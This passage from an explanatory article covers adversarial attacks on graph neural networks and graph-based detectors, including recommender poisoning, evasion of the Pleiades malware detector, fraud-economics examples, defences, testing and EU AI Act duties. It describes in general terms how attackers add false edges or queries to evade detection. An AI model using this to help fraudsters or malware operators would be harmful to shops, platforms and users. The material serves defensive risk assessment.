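Fake-profile attacks are usually a form of poisoning, because the platform learns from the profiles' clicks and ratings. Choi and colleagues cite several studies in which attacks made graph-based recommenders and other GNNs malfunction, including *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) and *Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks* (2023). They say the targeted models were basic GNNs such as GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

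The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018), later updated to cover more than a hundred papers, found that most research on attacks dealt with node classification. Its overview of applications cited only two studies of attacks and defences for link prediction, although companies use their largest graph networks mostly for this task.

To show that a seller could gain customers, a test would have to measure the list users see after any later ranking model has run, not just the GNN's output.

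### Malware that hides in a crowd of queries

*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the earliest attacks on a graph-based security system, Pleiades, which finds computers infected with malware. The attack did not involve a GNN, but a company had put the design of Pleiades into commercial use.

Some malware generates many domain names and tries them until it reaches one that its operator has registered. Most of the names don't exist, so infected computers make many failed lookups. To detect these infections, Pleiades builds a graph that joins each computer to the non-existent names it looked up, then groups names that the same computers requested. A classifier then uses the spelling of the names in each group to identify the malware family.

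The researchers built their own version of Pleiades and ran it on 12 days of records from a large telecommunications company, with about 262,000 computers and 1.8 million non-existent domain names a day. It found 12 new malware families, so the detector they attacked was one that worked.

In the first attack, infected computers also look up harmless-looking names that don't exist. Because the same computers request both kinds of name, the system groups the names together, and the classifier mislabels the mixed groups. It mislabelled one of 267 groups before the attack and all of them afterwards. The attack also worked when node2vec, which learns embeddings from random walks, replaced the original clustering method. The share of correctly labelled groups then fell from 89% to 0.8%.

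In the second attack, the infected computers have fewer lookups in common, so the names they look up no longer form a distinct group. This leaves the operator with fewer backup names. An operator who picked the reductions at random, with no way to test them, would have succeeded about 75% of the time.

These attackers needed much less information than those in the fraud studies. The weakest attacker knew how the system worked but saw only their own infected computers and public data, and did about as well in the first attack as an attacker with all the company's records. This is probably because almost nobody except the infected computers looks up these names, so the attacker controls nearly every edge in the relevant part of the graph. In payment fraud, other people and the platform also create records, which the fraudster doesn't control.

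The extra lookups did not make most infected computers much easier to spot, because about 91% of them were already among the 5% of computers with the most failed lookups. The others rose on average from about the 70th percentile to the 89th.

Simple defences worked fairly well against attacks the defender had seen. After Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier on groups that contained false names, it mislabelled an average of 7.3% of groups, even when the attacker added twice as many false names as in the training examples. False alarms became more common for most families, rising from 0.32% to 1.64% for one called Pykspa. Changing the clustering settings cut the success rate of the second attack from 75% to 25%. Chen and colleagues warn that retraining prepares the classifier only for the kinds of noise in its training data.

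The researchers also found evasion attempts in real traffic. Pykspa looked up a second set of generated names and a list of harmless ones alongside the names it needed, much as in the first attack. Its developers may have had another purpose, such as detecting when an analyst was studying the malware or making it harder to seize all the working names. Some newly discovered malware families were already getting past part of the researchers' system by adding an extra section to the front of each name. This exploited the spelling classifier, which had no such names in its training data, rather than the graph. After the researchers retrained the classifier on more families, it identified two later variants with high confidence.

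## What does the weakness mean for someone who runs such a model?

The experiments on fraud detectors and social networks show what an attacker could do with a given set of false edges. They show much less about whether anyone could afford those edges or what the damage would cost the company, so someone who runs a GNN has to work out both.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides terms for describing these attacks. It sorts them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its terms, a payment fraudster seeks an "integrity violation", a wrong output that serves the attacker, while a saboteur who wants to make the whole model useless seeks an "availability breakdown". Its list of the most common data types includes images,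 text and tables but not graphs, although the taxonomy is meant to apply to any type. It leaves out advice on how much risk to accept because that depends on the use.

### Prices, feedback, retraining and losses

An operator can start by listing every type of edge in the graph, who can create it and how much it costs to create. Staff can estimate these costs by trying to create the edges themselves. Edges that require an insider's help also have a cost. For example, Choi and colleagues note that people who commit medical insurance fraud may work with doctors or insurance agents to get fake diagnoses.

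Suppose that a fraud succeeds with probability $p_0$ without false edges and $p_1$ with them. If a success is worth $g$ to the attacker and the edges cost $c$, buying them pays when

$$(p_1-p_0)\,g>c$$

Attack papers mostly measure the change in probability. The operator can influence the other two terms, often without touching the model.

The operator next needs to establish what outsiders can observe. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who see a model's scores from those who see only its decisions, and report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure gives a sense of scale, although it doesn't come from graph models. A thousand test purchases at €10 each would cost €10,000, while a thousand searches on a shopping site would cost almost nothing.

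Retraining lets outsiders' data change the model itself. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe include millions of emails sent to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and altered ransomware samples submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In both, the attackers relied on the system learning continuously from new data. Retraining also did not undo the effect of false edges in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues.

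The last item is the cost of a wrong label, which depends on the kind of mistake. The two cases below and all the prices in the table are hypothetical.

| System | Edge | How an outsider gets it | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Purchase to a new email address | Registers an address | Near zero |
| Payments | Purchase to a device with no history | Buys a used phone | €50 |
| Payments | Account to an honest past purchase | Buys something cheap | €10 |
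| Payments | Account to a fraud report | The shop adds it, and outsiders cannot remove it | None |
| Recommender | Fake account to a product, by clicking | Opens an account | €0.10 |
| Recommender | Fake account to a product, by buying | Pays the site's commission on a sale to oneself | €3 |

### A payment-fraud model

An online shop uses a GNN to decide whether to accept each purchase. A thief with stolen card details can resell the goods from one order for €300. The shop accepts 20% of such orders from a new account, but 50% if the account has first made three small honest purchases. This preparation adds $0.3\times300=€90$ to the thief's expected takings and costs €30, or €80 with a separate phone for each account, so it is profitable in both cases.

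The shop could respond by limiting each order from a new account to goods worth €80 to a thief. The preparation would then gain the thief only €24 per order, less than the honest purchases cost. But if the thief can place five such orders before the cardholder complains, the gain is €120 and the preparation is profitable again. The limit therefore has to apply to an account's total spending until the shop has had time to learn of any fraud. It would also turn away some honest new customers with large orders.

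The shop's losses affect how hard the model is to fool. Suppose that a missed fraud costs €300 and refusing an honest customer costs €30. The shop should then refuse any purchase whose probability of fraud, $P$, satisfies

$$300P>30(1-P)$$

which means any purchase above about 9%. In most benchmarks, an attack on a two-class model succeeds once the wrong class becomes the more likely one. An attack that lowers the estimated probability of fraud from 90% to 40% would count as a success there, but this shop would still refuse the purchase. Published misclassification rates may therefore overstate the risk for a company that sets a cautious threshold, provided that the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate. A company that blocks only the most obvious fraud has the opposite problem.

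The thief learns whether each order went through. The shop can't delay its decision for long at a checkout, but for physical goods it can accept the order and cancel it before dispatch. The thief then waits longer for each result and can't easily tell whether the model, a rule or a member of staff caused the refusal. This makes experimenting slower and harder, but it doesn't hinder a thief who can evade the model without testing it first.

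Labels also arrive slowly. If the shop retrains every week and treats each purchase without a complaint as honest, some recent frauds will enter the training data with the wrong label. The shop could reduce this by waiting a few weeks before trusting "honest" labels, while adding confirmed frauds at once. The thief's preparatory purchases are a harder problem because they really are honest. They would let the thief control training examples but not their labels, which Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning.

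### A product recommender

A shopping site recommends products using a graph in which each click links a user to a product. A seller opens 1,000 fake accounts for €100 and has them click on the seller's product and on popular ones. If this brings 2,000 more real visitors, of whom 5% buy, and the seller earns €2 per sale, the attack brings in €200, which is €100 more than the accounts cost.

If only purchases created edges, the same 1,000 edges would cost €3,000 in commission, and the attacker would lose money. But the graph would be much sparser, which would hurt recommendations of new products most because few people have bought them yet. As a compromise, the site could keep the clicks but give less weight to those from accounts that have never bought anything.

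Feedback is much harder to hide here than at the shop. The seller can open the site from as many accounts as they like and see where the product appears. If the site recomputes its embeddings every night, the seller can run a new experiment every day. Personalised lists make the feedback noisier, but a patient seller can average the results over many accounts.

A single bad recommendation does the site very little harm, so having a person review each one would make no sense. Staff could instead check products that rise suddenly in the rankings because of activity from new accounts. The harm is greater if the product is a scam, or if honest sellers leave because cheaters outrank them.

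The consequences of a mistake could also be more serious if another team reuses the embeddings, as Snapchat's engineers did in models that detect bad actors. Someone who assessed only the recommender would then miss the most serious mistakes.

### Why new accounts are the most exposed

In Ngo and colleagues' tests, nodes with few edges were much easier to mislabel than well-connected ones. New accounts have few edges, so they are probably the most exposed group on a real platform. This is an inference from benchmarks, mostly citation networks, and the experiments did not measure account age.

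A false input shifts the mean more for an account with few genuine inputs, such as a new one. New accounts are also the easiest for a fraudster to replace after a mistake.

A fraud team knows little about a new account even when nobody is attacking the model, and many teams probably treat new accounts with suspicion. If a strict rule already applies to them, the model's label matters less. Old accounts are not necessarily safe either, because thieves can hijack them, and eBay found that some fraudsters cultivate accounts for months.

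Ngo and colleagues suggest that future defences protect low-degree nodes first. For an operator, that could mean relying less on the GNN until an account has a reasonable number of edges that were hard to create. Counting edges alone would not be enough, since a fraudster can easily link fake accounts to each other.

### Would a real attacker bother with an algorithm?

One view is that the threat is mostly academic. Real fraudsters seldom see the graph, and many published attacks are too slow for large networks. Fraudsters may also have easier options. Vassilev and colleagues summarise a study in which Apruzzese and others examined a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and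 blurring images, rather than optimisation.

Attackers also target face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, with methods that included masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. None of the real-world evasion or poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list for predictive models involves a GNN.

The opposing view is that the lack of reported attacks reflects secrecy. Banks publish little about their fraud models, and a company has no obvious reason to announce that someone has evaded one. The company may not know either, because a disguised fraud looks like any other missed fraud when the complaint arrives, and the complaint doesn't identify the edge that caused the model to miss it.

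The lack of reports is some evidence against frequent attacks but very weak evidence against occasional ones. If each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten attacks became public and about a 5% chance that none of sixty did. The assumed 5% chance of an attack becoming public is a guess, and a lower figure would make the lack of reports even weaker evidence.

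More sophisticated attacks are also feasible. Researchers evaded the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training a copy of its model and using what they learned to attack the real system. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a demonstration that did not lead to real-world attacks. For GNNs, Ngo and colleagues and Choi and colleagues have both released their code, so an attacker would not need to invent a method. Obtaining a useful part of the graph would usually be harder.

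The academic view seems right about the methods most fraudsters use now, but the weakness can still do harm. A thief who builds up a history of honest activity exploits the same averaging as Nettack, without calculating anything. An operator should plan first for simple tricks that many people can copy, and then for the rare attacker with inside information.

### Protection outside the model

Since false edges cannot change the output of a model that ignores edges, the simplest safeguard is to run such a model alongside the GNN and act on whichever score is more suspicious:

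$$s=\max(s_{\text{graph}},\,s_{\text{no edges}})$$

If the GNN gives a purchase a fraud score of 0.2 and the second model gives it 0.7, the system uses the higher score, 0.7. Someone who tampers only with edges after training can't push the final score below 0.7. However, using both models can cause more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of honest purchases, the two together could flag up to 2%. A fraudster could also alter the features that the second model uses.

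Fixed rules, such as the spending limit above, have a similar advantage because no change to the graph can relax them. But fraudsters can discover a simple rule and stay just within it, so the spending limit should be low enough that the company can afford the resulting losses.

The system could also score an account twice, with and without its most recent edges. The fraudulent account in the earlier example scored 0.4 before it linked to an innocent-looking one and −0.16 afterwards. A drop that large from one new edge would be a good reason to send the account to a reviewer. The check would miss a fraudster who waits until the edge is no longer recent. It would also help little with new accounts, which have no older edges.

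Some evidence supports human review. The phishing detector sent pages it was unsure about to security analysts, and the adversarial examples in the study came from those pages. But an attack that makes a model confidently wrong would never reach the analysts, so reviewers also need a random sample of confident approvals. If a company approves 100,000 purchases a day, 500 of them disguised frauds, and its staff check 200 at random, they would find about one fraud a day. That could reveal a trend over a month but would stop very few thefts.

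Monitoring can also miss targeted attacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ordinary performance measures usually reveal poisoning that damages a whole model, but poisoning aimed at a few targets is notoriously hard to defend against. In the fraud-gang experiment, a detector's error rate outside the gang hardly changed. Tracking errors separately for new accounts and watching for sudden increases in edges around a single node would be more useful.

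They describe one technique for cleaning training data, which drops an example if adding it makes the model less accurate. This could catch crude sabotage, but it could miss a few false edges around one account because they would barely affect overall accuracy. They also recommend access controls and records of where data came from. Such records would help an operator find and remove every edge that a fraudulent account had created, but the model would still need retraining afterward.

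### A minimum test before deployment

A useful test starts with the model the company intends to use, tuned and tested on several splits of the data, as in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. A fraud team should usually split the data by date instead of at random, because the live model will classify purchases made after its training ended.

The budget should be in money instead of edges. If creating or deleting edge $e$ costs the attacker $c_e$, the test allows any set of changes with

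$$\sum_e c_e\le B$$

and gives an infinite price to changes that outsiders can't make. In the payment example, a budget of €80 would buy one phone and three honest purchases, or eight honest purchases, but it could never remove a fraud report. If new accounts are almost free, the budget should allow many of them.

The team should then try at least three kinds of attack, including a naive one and a transferred one. A naive attack takes little compute, and in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark it often did better against defended models than optimised attacks did. A transferred attack is designed on a surrogate model, as an outsider with some data might do. Wu and colleagues propose a measure of how well such attacks transfer from one GNN to another, which would help a company judge how much keeping its model secret protects it.

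The last is an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat a particular defence. The attackers in the benchmark didn't know the defence, but a company can't assume the same of real attackers, since employees who leave or explanations that leak could reveal it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, and cite a study in which adaptive attacks defeated 13 published defences.

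The results should be broken down by degree and by the age of the account. Suppose that 3% of accounts are new and that an attack fools the model on 60% of those but only 5% of the rest. The overall rate is

$$0.03\times60\%+0.97\times5\%\approx6.7\%$$

which looks tolerable and hides the group that fraudsters would use. Each group also needs enough targets. With 50 targets and a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is about four percentage points. With 1,000 it is about one.

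For each group, the team should look at the most damaging attack instead of the average, and compare the result with a model that ignores edges. Suppose that the GNN catches 80% of fraud normally and 50% under attack, while the other model always catches 70%. If a share $a$ of fraudsters use the attack, the GNN catches more fraud as long as

$$80-30a>70$$

so it is the better choice while fewer than a third of them do. That share may grow once fraudsters learn what works, so the company should repeat the comparison after deployment.

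Passing such a test would not prove that the model is safe. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing is still worthwhile because it can block many kinds of attack and make an attack take more effort than most attackers will spend.

### What the rules require

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties, but only some GNNs fall under them.

The main provision on robustness is Article 15, which covers "high-risk" AI systems and is given in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. They must also resist unauthorised outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to "data poisoning" and "adversarial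 examples", the Act's terms for most of the attacks on GNNs.

The measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Article 15 sets no attack budget, test or pass mark, so a provider could not show compliance by quoting accuracy under Nettack alone. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, and a model that ignores the graph's edges could serve as one. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A fraud model could create such a loop if it learned only from the purchases it had accepted.

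Annex III of the Act lists many high-risk uses. Point 5, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A graph model that scores borrowers, like the one at Weixin Pay, would therefore probably have to meet Article 15 if a lender used it in the EU. The hypothetical payment-fraud model would not fall under this category, although it faces more determined attackers. Point 5 doesn't list product recommenders either.

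Some systems both detect fraud and assess creditworthiness. *High risk ai in financial services*, an article by the law firm William Fry republished on Mondaq, explains how the Commission's draft guidelines treat these systems. A system whose main purpose is to detect fraud is not high-risk. The guidelines usually treat systems against money laundering similarly, unless they also assess creditworthiness.

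Point 5 also covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but William Fry points out that this category has no exception for fraud detection. A health insurer that added fraud detection to its pricing model would still have a high-risk system, unless the fraud detector was a truly separate system with its own purpose.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. One stated reason is that technical standards were late. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in Article 15 and aim to inform the standards and benchmarks that would make it easier to apply.

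A lender whose credit model is in use before December 2027 will generally have to comply only if it significantly changes the model's design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.
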